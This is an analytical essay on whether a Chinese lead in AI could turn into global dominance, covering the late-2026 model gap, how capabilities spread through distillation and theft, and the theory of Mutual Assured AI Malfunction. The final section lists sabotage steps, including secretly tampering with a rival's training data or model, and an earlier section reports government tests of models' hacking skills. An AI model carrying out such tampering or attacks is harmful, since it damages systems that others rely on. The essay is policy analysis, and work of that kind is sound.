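# How a Chinese Lead in AI Could Become Global Dominance, and What Stands in the Way

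## What global dominance means and where the AI balance stands

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and many people in government and industry expect whichever comes out ahead to gain power over everyone else. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the American investor Marc Andreessen, who has called Chinese "global dominance" the greatest single risk of AI. The United States is ahead at the end of 2026, so the claim is that if China took the lead, that lead could give it control over the world and not only over East Asia. Whether that is true depends largely on what "lead" and "control" mean. Observers dispute what Beijing wants, but the question here is what a lead would enable it to do.

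### Degrees of dominance

A state has regional dominance when it can set the terms of security and trade for its neighbours and keep outside powers from overruling it. Global dominance is the same ability over all states, including rival great powers, which are the hardest to dominate. A country that could impose its terms on a hundred and fifty small states would still not dominate the world if one or two large ones could safely refuse.

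Most of the power that states have over each other is weaker than this. Influence is the weakest form. Other governments listen, perhaps because they want investment, but they can refuse without losing much. Leverage is stronger. A state has leverage when it can change another state's choices by threatening a loss that the other cannot easily avoid. Control is stronger still, because the other state cannot practically refuse on most subjects for years at a time. The boundaries are blurry, and it is often easier to say which form a case is closer to than to classify it exactly.

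The United States after 1945 shows how strict this definition is. It had the world's largest economy, a navy without a rival and, until August 1949, the only atomic bombs, yet it could not dictate to the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Prague in February 1948, and when Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin a few months later, the United States responded by flying in food and coal. By this definition, it was the world's leading power but did not dominate the world. Perhaps no state has ever met the definition. Even in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States failed to persuade Pakistan not to test nuclear weapons after India had done so. The definition should still be strict, because people make the strong claim that AI could bring global dominance, and that claim would be true by default if every leading power counted as dominant.

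Brazil mines about nine-tenths of the world's niobium, a metal that makes steel stronger. If it stopped exporting niobium, steelmakers would struggle for a year or two, then switch to vanadium or titanium, and mining companies would open deposits elsewhere. Brazil therefore has leverage, but only on a narrow set of subjects and for a limited time, which falls short of global dominance. China has much stronger leverage of the same kind through rare earths.

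The usual term for the extreme case, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2014 he wrote that an actor has this advantage when its lead in technology and other areas is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in the research group Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The actor might never use this ability. A decisive strategic advantage is also a stronger condition than global dominance, because the actor could end its rivals' existence as independent states, not just set the terms on which they live.

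### How dependence becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman explained the basic mechanism in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Nazi Germany's trade in south-eastern Europe as a main case. Trade benefits both sides, so either can hurt the other by stopping it, and the side that would lose less has the leverage. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade. Ending that trade would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany. Both governments could see this, so Germany had influence over Bulgaria without having to make a threat. Because leverage comes from this asymmetric dependence, two large economies that need each other equally gain little of it, however much they trade.

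The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks. Banking and internet traffic run through a few hubs, which nearly everyone uses because everyone else does. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks, disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union sanctions, after heavy American pressure. Iran's trade with Belgium was tiny, so trade shares would not have revealed the danger.

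Farrell and Newman call the power to shut others out the chokepoint effect. Applied to minerals and chips as well as networks, a chokepoint is a supply stage or network node that one state can close and that others need and cannot soon replace. Closing it gives every user a reason to develop an alternative, so the leverage tends to be greatest before anyone uses it. A great power may also be able to retaliate by closing a chokepoint of its own, which a country like Iran mostly cannot do.

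### Two ways of leading in AI

A frontier lead means having more capable AI systems than anyone else. A deployment lead means having AI in wider and cheaper use, at home or abroad. A country can have either without the other, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as making different bets on which will count. American money goes mainly into the most advanced chips and models. China also competes on models, but puts more weight on rapid adoption across its economy, cheap models that are "good enough", and exporting whole technology packages to developing countries.

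Different routes to global power need different kinds of AI lead. Undermining nuclear deterrence would take an enormous frontier lead, because the other side needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate. Breaking into foreign power grids and telephone networks also favours whoever has the best model, at least until the defenders get something similar. For an attack on Taiwan or operations far from home, a better model helps only as far as the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can put it to use in ships, drones and headquarters. Deployment matters most for digital dependence in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), and for technical standards, cables and satellites. Economic growth fast enough to outweigh the rest of the world would need both kinds of lead. Export controls on minerals need neither, because they rely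 on refineries that China would have even without AI.

A Chinese lead at the frontier might also look different from the American one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, notes that only three American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) contest the frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. He suggests that no single Chinese company may ever beat the Americans on every measure, and that different firms might instead lead in different areas, as ByteDance has in video generation with Seedance. A lead in video would do little for any of the routes above. It therefore helps to ask people who warn of a Chinese lead, as the commentator Bauschard (2026) does in *The Race to What?*, which capabilities they mean, how large the lead would be and how long it would last.

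### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, each route is an argument of the same form:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would give China some capability that it would otherwise lack.
2. The capability would work outside East Asia.
3. It would be enough to compel states that resist, including strong ones.
4. It would last, in spite of copying and countermeasures.

A route fails if any of its four premises is false, though China may have got quite far by then. For example, a route that fails at the third premise can still produce leverage over weak states. A route can also be unlikely to succeed even when each premise is likely to hold. If each premise has, purely for illustration, a 70 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$. Having several routes raises the odds that at least one works, but by less than if the routes were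 independent, because those that rely on AI share the fourth premise and so tend to fail together.

The first premise needs scrutiny because some routes to dominance may be real but depend little on AI. Minerals are the obvious candidate. Such a route would be a reason to worry about China's power, but not about its lead in AI.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the boldest version of the argument the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research, which would speed up progress most for whoever has the best systems, so that a small initial lead would widen until nobody could close it. They expect the leader to use the same systems for cyberattacks that disable an enemy's retaliatory forces, missile defences good enough to undo mutual deterrence, and huge coordinated drone swarms. With these capabilities,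 it could easily disarm its rivals and shut down their AI programmes.

In this version, all four premises depend on one step, the gap that widens by itself. The doctrine is powerful if that step is right, but it fails if followers can copy the leader quickly enough. Forethought finds the same difficulty on a more peaceful path, where the leading country attacks nobody and grows until it produces almost all of the world's output. It tentatively concludes that the leader likely could do this, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and it is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

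### The position in late 2026

The strongest models are American. In late October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, with 58 points. OpenAI's best model had 57 and Google's had 50. The top Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. In December the Chinese company MiniMax reached 47, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*. That is eleven points below Opus 5.5's October score, and the comparison leaves out any American models released since. MiniMax is improving quickly, as its previous model had scored 19. Its head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, expected the gap to shrink but would not promise that the next version would beat Opus 5.5, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

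The best open-weight models, meaning those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese. But not all of the highest-scoring Chinese models are open. Artificial Analysis lists MiniMax-M4 as proprietary, and at the time of the October ranking Moonshot had promised but not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best models available for download that month were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both Chinese. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports a score of 32 for both, which is 26 points below the top score.

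The time it takes to catch up is more informative than points on an index, which are hard to interpret. The research group Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Epoch AI separately estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. But in April CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged one of these open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind.

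Others think the gap is almost gone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, puts it at around 3 per cent. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios ran *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi had ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a well-known ranking of text models.

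A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which measured the same model's hacking skills. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models used an average of 20 of these flaws to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while Kimi K3 couldn't do this with any of them.

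Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of test. Until October, the Artificial Analysis index put the best open-weight model 3 points behind the leader. Then Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index so that 60 per cent of it rested on private questions or hidden answers, and the gap grew to 12 points. (This comparison counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight.) Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, which would inflate their models' scores. The new index also gives more weight to long tasks that a model does by itself, so leaked questions may not explain all of the increase.

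There is also evidence that the gap is narrowing. The British institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber skills, compared with six to ten through most of 2025, according to results quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). The lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks. The larger and smaller estimates of the gap both show an American lead of months, but the larger ones are probably more relevant to the routes to global power, which depend on long, unfamiliar and difficult work rather than popularity in a chat ranking.

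### What winning would mean

*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs essay summarised by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that governments and companies are racing for supremacy in AI without a clear idea of what winning looks like or what it would bring them. American officials, for example, have defined winning differently. Transformer reports that key officials under President Biden came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, might gain lasting dominance. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means the world runs on American technology. The Biden officials had in mind something like a decisive strategic advantage and Sacks a deployment lead, and a country could win by one standard but lose by the other.

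Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attempts a fuller account of the stakes. Anthropic makes the Claude models, competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls on the chips they use, so it is not neutral. The paper assumes that the political systems in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for everyone. In its first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, democracies set the norms, and Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the second, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind and China adopts AI faster. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, particularly in poorer countries, and PLA hackers gain further access to infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

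The introduction to the scenarios mentions China "even overtaking America", but China never does so in the detailed version of the second scenario. It stays slightly behind at the frontier and gains through deployment and hacking, which fits Anthropic's remark that fast adoption could outweigh weaker models. Beijing ends up with "significant influence" over the markets it supplies, an ability to disrupt other countries' infrastructure, and a more favourable military balance. On the scale above, that is influence and a good deal of leverage. Anthropic does not describe China dictating terms to the United States, or the remaining steps by which a Chinese lead would become global dominance. It also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good.

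## How regional powers have become global ones

Since the Industrial Revolution, Britain, the United States and, to a lesser degree, the Soviet Union have turned domestic strength into global influence. Germany and Japan tried to dominate their own regions, but were defeated and occupied. None of the five dominated the other great powers, and the reasons are relevant to what China could achieve with a lead in AI.

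### Why oceans protect great powers

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that a great power can at most dominate its own region. He gives two reasons in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest. The first is that sending an army across an ocean and keeping it supplied is very difficult, especially against another great power. Mearsheimer called this obstacle "the stopping power of water" in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). The second is that nationalism makes a hostile country hard to occupy and rule, even if it is a minor power that is easier to defeat.

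An army that invades by land can bring up fuel and reinforcements by road and rail, but a seaborne force has to get everything past submarines, mines and aircraft. It also has to land a small part of its strength first and hold on while the defenders gather theirs. Nobody has tried to invade a great power at full strength across an ocean. The Allies needed almost 7,000 vessels and thousands of aircraft to get about 156,000 troops into Normandy on 6 June 1944, even though they started from a friendly island roughly 100 miles away and most of the German army was fighting in the east.

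James Quinlivan, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, suggested in 1995 that controlling a hostile population can take 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, occupying Japan would take about 2.5 million people, more than the entire PLA.

Mearsheimer also expects a state that dominates its own region to stop others from doing the same elsewhere, because a state with no dangerous neighbours is free to interfere in distant regions. He credits the United States with a key part in ending four bids for regional dominance: two by Germany, one by Japan and one by the Soviet Union. His 2001 book argues that states cannot achieve global dominance, but makes an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority over all its rivals. To turn a lead in AI into global dominance, China would need AI to give it that superiority or to make oceans and occupations much less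 of an obstacle.

### Reach without conquest: Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States gained worldwide reach without conquering the other great powers. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that in 1860 Britain had about 2 per cent of the world's people but made about a fifth of its manufactured goods. Britain turned this industrial strength into global power through the world's largest navy, coaling stations along the main sea routes, and London's banks and insurers. In the First Opium War (1839–42), a British fleet that included armed steamships defeated China, whose economy was several times larger than Britain's. Britain then forced China to open five ports to British trade and give up Hong Kong.

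The fleet was much less useful against European armies. In 1863, near the peak of British power, the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, hinted that Britain would fight for Denmark. Prussia and Austria invaded Denmark the next year, and Britain stayed out because it had no continental ally willing to fight and its army was far too small. Britain later lost its lead mostly because other countries' industries grew, and by 1913 the United States and Germany both manufactured more than it did.

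The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, but the United States had no lasting worldwide military reach until the 1940s. It ordered its first modern battleships in 1890, took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and opened the Panama Canal in 1914. It had sent about two million soldiers to France by the end of the First World War, and then it brought them home. In 1939 its army had fewer than 200,000 men. By August 1945 the country had 12 million people in uniform and 99 aircraft carriers, most of them small. The economy had been large enough to support a global military for decades, but it took a world war for the country to mobilise it. The new forces also needed bases on other countries' territory. In 1940, for example, Britain granted the United States 99-year leases on bases in Newfoundland, Bermuda and the Caribbean in a deal that brought Britain fifty old destroyers.

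Finance gave the United States leverage even over its allies. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 to retake the Suez Canal, Washington blocked international support for the pound, and Britain stopped within days. That is a rare case of financial pressure making a great power, though a declining one, abandon a war.

The United States met little resistance as it rose. An article in E-International Relations attributes this to two unusual conditions: the country had no neighbours strong enough to balance against it, and the European great powers had little reason to contain it. (Balancing means arming, forming alliances or cutting ties to stop one power from dominating.) This may also reflect a more general pattern. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied coalitions over five centuries and found that states often balanced against the strongest power in Europe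 but much less often against the leading sea power. When power at sea was more concentrated, the coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller, and states more often allied with it. They argue that sea powers mostly want access to markets, so they threaten other great powers less than a large army next door does.

The objection is right about reach, but it doesn't refute Mearsheimer's claim about dominance. Britain could force open Chinese ports but couldn't save Denmark. The other great powers tolerated its navy partly because a navy could not march on their capitals. They would presumably stop tolerating a sea power that tried to use its position to dictate to them.

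### Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union

By 1913 Germany was making more than twice as much steel as Britain. From 1898 it used this industry to build the world's second-largest navy, but its ships could reach the Atlantic only through the Channel or between Scotland and Norway. The naval programme helped persuade Britain to settle its quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and when war came the Royal Navy closed both exits. In the Second World War Germany defeated France in six weeks. It then failed to cross the Channel, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and attacked the Soviet Union with Britain still undefeated.

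Japan had more success at sea. Between December 1941 and May 1942, its carriers and transports helped it take Hong Kong, Malaya, Singapore, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. But its economy was about a fifth the size of the American one, and it had bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies in the summer of 1941. The oilfields Japan captured were thousands of miles away, and American submarines and aircraft then sank most of the merchant ships it needed to bring the oil home.

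The Soviet Union gained worldwide reach without dominating its own region. It had nuclear weapons from 1949, and by the 1970s it was arming allies in Africa and Asia, backing Cuban troops in Angola and keeping warships in the Indian Ocean. During this time Western Europe was allied with the United States, and China had turned from a Soviet ally into an enemy. Regional dominance therefore makes worldwide reach easier but isn't necessary. The cost was enormous for an economy that was never much more than half the size of the American one, and the Soviet Union could not sustain it.

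### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Geography doesn't explain why some countries had so much more industry than others. The common explanation is that they were the first to dominate important new industries, such as cotton or chemicals, and collected the profits. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues instead that power shifts toward countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. Such a technology, for example electricity, has uses in many industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Spreading it takes decades, and Ding thinks it is limited more by how many ordinary engineers and technicians can adapt the technology than by a shortage of brilliant inventors.

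Ding's best case is the late nineteenth century. German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes before 1914, and German universities led in chemistry. But the United States became the leading industrial economy, which Ding argues was because it spread machine tools and standardised parts from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where more of the economy adopted computers.

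One weakness of the theory is that general-purpose technologies are easier to identify in hindsight than in advance. This matters less for AI because many people already expect it to spread everywhere. For example, *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) compares it to electricity and the internet.

If Ding is right, leading at the AI frontier by some months would do little for China's long-run power unless its companies, hospitals and ministries also used AI better than their American counterparts. A lead in deployment would matter more, but mainly when the deployment is within China. If offices in Nairobi run on Chinese models, most of the productivity gain goes to Kenya. China gets revenue and perhaps leverage, which is a different route to power from the one Ding describes.

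It is unclear whether China or the United States is better at spreading AI. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better at diffusing key technologies, whereas JPMorganChase sees rapid adoption as the centre of China's strategy. Some of what China does looks more like the approach Ding criticises. According to Williams, the city of Hefei runs twelve government-backed venture funds to build up emerging industries such as quantum computing. A strong quantum industry in Hefei would not by itself get AI into the country's small factories. Local and municipal governments, which supplied two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022, are also losing property and tax revenue.

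### China compared with earlier challengers

China's geography is more like Germany's than like Britain's or America's. Its ports open onto seas enclosed by the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and Borneo. American allies hold much of the chain. China has land borders with fourteen countries, including nuclear-armed India and Russia, and Japan is just across the water. Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, sees only a remote chance of any state dominating Eurasia and says that China's geography makes expansion difficult.

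Mearsheimer predicted that if China kept growing, it would try to dominate Asia and that most of its neighbours, including India, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam and Russia, would join the United States in containing it. He has so far been wrong about Russia, which has moved closer to China since 2014, but Japan has drawn closer to the United States. China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, while the United States has such treaties with about fifty countries.

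Distance may help China outside Asia. If Levy and Thompson's pattern holds, countries that trade with China and have no border or island dispute with it have little reason to balance against it. Brazil or Kenya could take Chinese technology with less worry than Vietnam. Much like the Soviet Union, China might then gain influence worldwide while its neighbours still resisted, though it has far more to sell than the Soviet Union did.

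China is much stronger in industry than the failed challengers were. It produces close to 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods by value, a larger share than Britain's at its peak and about the same as that of the United States in 1913.

### Whether China is already displacing the United States

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth think industrial size has become a worse guide to military reach than it used to be. In their 2016 article, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century*, they point out that Germany took only a few years in the 1930s to go from being largely disarmed to being able to conquer most of Europe. A modern combat aircraft, by contrast, takes 15 to 20 years to get from research to production, and commanders need long practice to use such weapons together. China also started further behind. Between 2000 and 2014 it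 spent $1.5 trillion on defence, compared with $8.7 trillion for the United States, and the technological gap between them was larger than those between earlier challengers and leaders.

Some of Brooks and Wohlforth's assessment is out of date. They suggested watching whether China could mass-produce good jet engines and build fairly quiet nuclear submarines. China now fits its own engines to its J-20 stealth fighters, and its AI models are only months behind American ones. A lead in AI would probably help China most with design and software, and less with the experience that crews and commanders get from operating far from home.

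In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) still place the United States well above China, but concede that China now contests the seas near its coast and that Washington needs its allies more than before to make sanctions work. In a reply on the Cato Institute's website, the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson agrees that the United States is the most powerful country but argues that it is no longer the only great power at the top.

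Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, goes further in *The Long Game* (2021), where he uses Communist Party documents to argue that China has been working to displace American power, at first in Asia and since about 2016 worldwide. The documents are mainly evidence of China's aims. He makes his argument about capacity in *Underestimating China*, a 2025 essay with Kurt Campbell, which says China has twice America's manufacturing capacity and about 200 times its shipbuilding capacity.

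Brooks prefers to compare profits. In Dartmouth's *How Undergraduate Research Reframed the U.S.–China Power Balance* (2025), an interview about their book *Command of Commerce*, he and Ben Vagle say American firms earn 38 per cent of the world's profits and Chinese firms about 16 per cent. In high technology the American share is 55 per cent. They also think official figures overstate China's GDP, putting it at about two-thirds of America's when it is slightly less than half.

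Both sets of figures can be right, because they measure different kinds of power. Ownership of profitable technology companies matters most for sanctions, since a government can order its own firms to stop selling. Factories and shipyards matter more in a long war, when each side has to replace what it loses. Doshi's numbers are a good reason to doubt that the United States could outproduce China as it outproduced Japan.

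Even if China fully took over the United States' position, it would not dominate the world, because the United States never has. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, Foreign Affairs, 2002) projected that the United States would soon spend more on defence than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, yet the United States could not keep North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006. To make China globally dominant, an AI lead would have to give it much more power than the United States had then.

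### How far the history applies to AI

Very few regional powers have become global ones. Britain and the United States were both naval powers, but both also had elected legislatures, deep financial markets and the English language, and two examples are too few to show which of these mattered. One way to learn more from so few cases is to ask what would have happened if particular events had gone differently. *The Lead Economy Sequence in World Politics* does this with eight counterfactuals covering a thousand years, from Song China to the United States. Counterfactuals can show which events an explanation depends on, but nobody can check whether the answers are right.

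War also helped the winners by weakening their rivals. In 1945 the United States made perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods, partly because its competitors' factories were in ruins. Without the two world wars it would probably still have become the strongest country, but it might have had several rivals of similar strength and far fewer bases abroad. China can't count on a similar advantage, because a war that ruined the other great powers today would very likely ruin China as well.

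AI differs most from earlier technologies in that it could supply its own labour. Steam engines needed mechanics and factories needed workers, so population and training limited how fast a country could grow. Advanced AI could do much of the engineering needed to deploy it, for example by rewriting a company's software or redesigning its production line. The shortage of skilled people that Ding describes would then matter less, and a country that leads in developing AI might come to lead in using it within a few years instead of several decades. China would benefit more than most countries, because its working-age population is shrinking. Robots and automated surveillance might also reduce the number of soldiers that an occupation needs. But China would still have India, Russia and Japan as neighbours, and all three could use AI to strengthen their defences.

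## How long a Chinese AI lead could last and how rivals could cut it short

Every route that relies on AI requires the lead to last long enough for China to turn it into power. The time needed depends on what China would do with the lead, because uses of a better model can take anywhere from weeks to decades.

### Lead time and conversion time

People usually measure the AI gap between two countries by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best today. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap matters more here because it is how long the leader has a capability to itself, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips, talent and help from AI.

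An AI lead turns into power fastest through software. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new AI capability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, in "weeks, not years". That is plausible for hacking, but fielding a swarm also requires having enough drones. Factories and weapons take years to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, and new combat aircraft take much longer. Alliances and deep dependence usually take decades to develop.

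Suppose China has a seven-month lead and uses it to start work on a weapon that takes three years to develop. When American AI reaches the same level, China still has 29 months of work left. If the United States then builds the same weapon equally fast, China is the only country with the weapon for seven months. Those months could be dangerous if the weapon could win a war quickly, but the United States would have had more than two years to notice the programme and prepare a defence. If the lead were longer than three years, the weapon would be ready before the United States could start.

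A small lead can matter if it persists. A country that stayed seven months ahead for ten years would always have the best model to sell, which could make other countries dependent on it, even if rivals matched each new capability within seven months.

### How AI capability spreads

Some AI advances spread publicly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and kept most of the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, described its own method in a paper and let anyone download the model. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, R1 scores 139, between OpenAI's o1-mini at 137 and the full o1 at 143. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Tencent, for example, hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist in 2025.

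Another channel is distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. They paid for each difficult answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked. Distillation transfers only selected skills from the stronger model, and the follower still needs advanced chips.

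Companies may do this on a much larger scale. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In AsiaOne's report, a US official says Washington believes distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

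Recent delays suggest that distillation matters a good deal and that a leader can obstruct it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Z.AI is behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model, which the company says performs like models about three or four times its size.

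A rival would gain much more by stealing a trained model than by copying its answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale whose top level means a company can keep out well-resourced states even when breaking in is those states' top priority. They put AI companies at level two or three and think reaching level four or five would take far more than a few months of fixes. The United States would still need chips to run a stolen Chinese model and engineers to improve it, but it has plenty of both.

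If China led, American companies could learn from Chinese papers and downloadable models, and train their own models on the outputs of those Chinese companies sold abroad. China could keep its best models secret and at home, but it would then lose much of the foreign use that creates digital dependence. It might avoid this tradeoff by exporting its second-best models, provided they were still better or cheaper than what American companies offered.

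The American lead is the best available guide to how long a Chinese one might last. Epoch AI put the American lead at seven months on average and CAISI estimated eight, but expectations changed a lot in 2026. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Kimi K3 for at least another six months, according to Fortune (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, then declared that China had caught up (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

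The largest gap Epoch AI has found between American and Chinese AI since 2023 is 14 months. Even a Chinese lead that long would be too short to build most new weapons or factories, though it would be long enough to use AI for hacking. American companies would probably trail a Chinese leader by less than Chinese companies trail now, because they would have more chips.

### Whether automated research would widen a lead

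These estimates would be a poor guide if AI took over AI research, as supporters of the dominance doctrine expect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that can do world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at the old speed. According to the paper, the leader's advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

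Copying might also get harder. Spies and reverse engineers work at human speed, however fast their rival's AI is. An automated laboratory would have few employees who could leave or sell secrets, and its AI could help defend its network.

But followers would have AI too, and could use it to copy the leader faster. A follower seven months behind might reach the same tenfold speed-up seven months later. If the leader's research had slowed by then because the remaining improvements were harder to find, the gap would shrink again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the size of these diminishing returns a key uncertainty.

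The evidence so far is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. But Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A strong feedback loop should bend that line upwards, unless points become harder to earn near the top of the scale.

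Epoch AI's figures hint slightly that progress at the frontier has sped up this year. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have averaged 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, closed models would need about seven months to gain 8 points, but the measured lag is only four months. The difference could also just be because new models arrive in jumps.

If automating AI research already widened leads, the American lead should have grown, because American companies have had better models and more chips to automate research with. The lead did not clearly grow in the first half of 2026, although distillation and rented American chips helped Chinese companies keep up.

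China would also be in a weaker position than the United States to start such a loop. Automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute (the processing power of the chips used to train and run AI) turns into an advantage in algorithms. If China led in AI but had fewer chips than the United States, it could run fewer automated researchers and would need much better algorithms to make up for this.

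### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The United States could also try to slow a Chinese leader, most mildly by restricting chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips abroad, according to sources quoted by The Business Times. Such rules would slow China less if it made enough good chips of its own, which it might have to do to take the lead.

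Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to go much further. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. A state that saw a rival approaching AI dominance, or about to lose control of a very powerful AI, would fear for its survival and sabotage the project. Because every state would expect this, the threat should deter bids for dominance. The attacks could escalate in five steps:

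1. Espionage shows what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished AI is disappointing.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres, although the three authors think this is probably unnecessary.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

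Secret tampering might be enough to counter a short lead. A ruined training run that set China back six months would remove most of a seven-month lead. Ending the Chinese programme would be far harder. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the precedent of Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and carried on enriching uranium.

One weakness of MAIM as a deterrent is that it needs a red line that both sides recognise, but AI improves in small steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step would bring dominance. If AI had numbered capability levels, they suggest, a country might have to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15 to dominate them. There would then be no obvious time to attack, and China could sincerely believe that it had not crossed any line.

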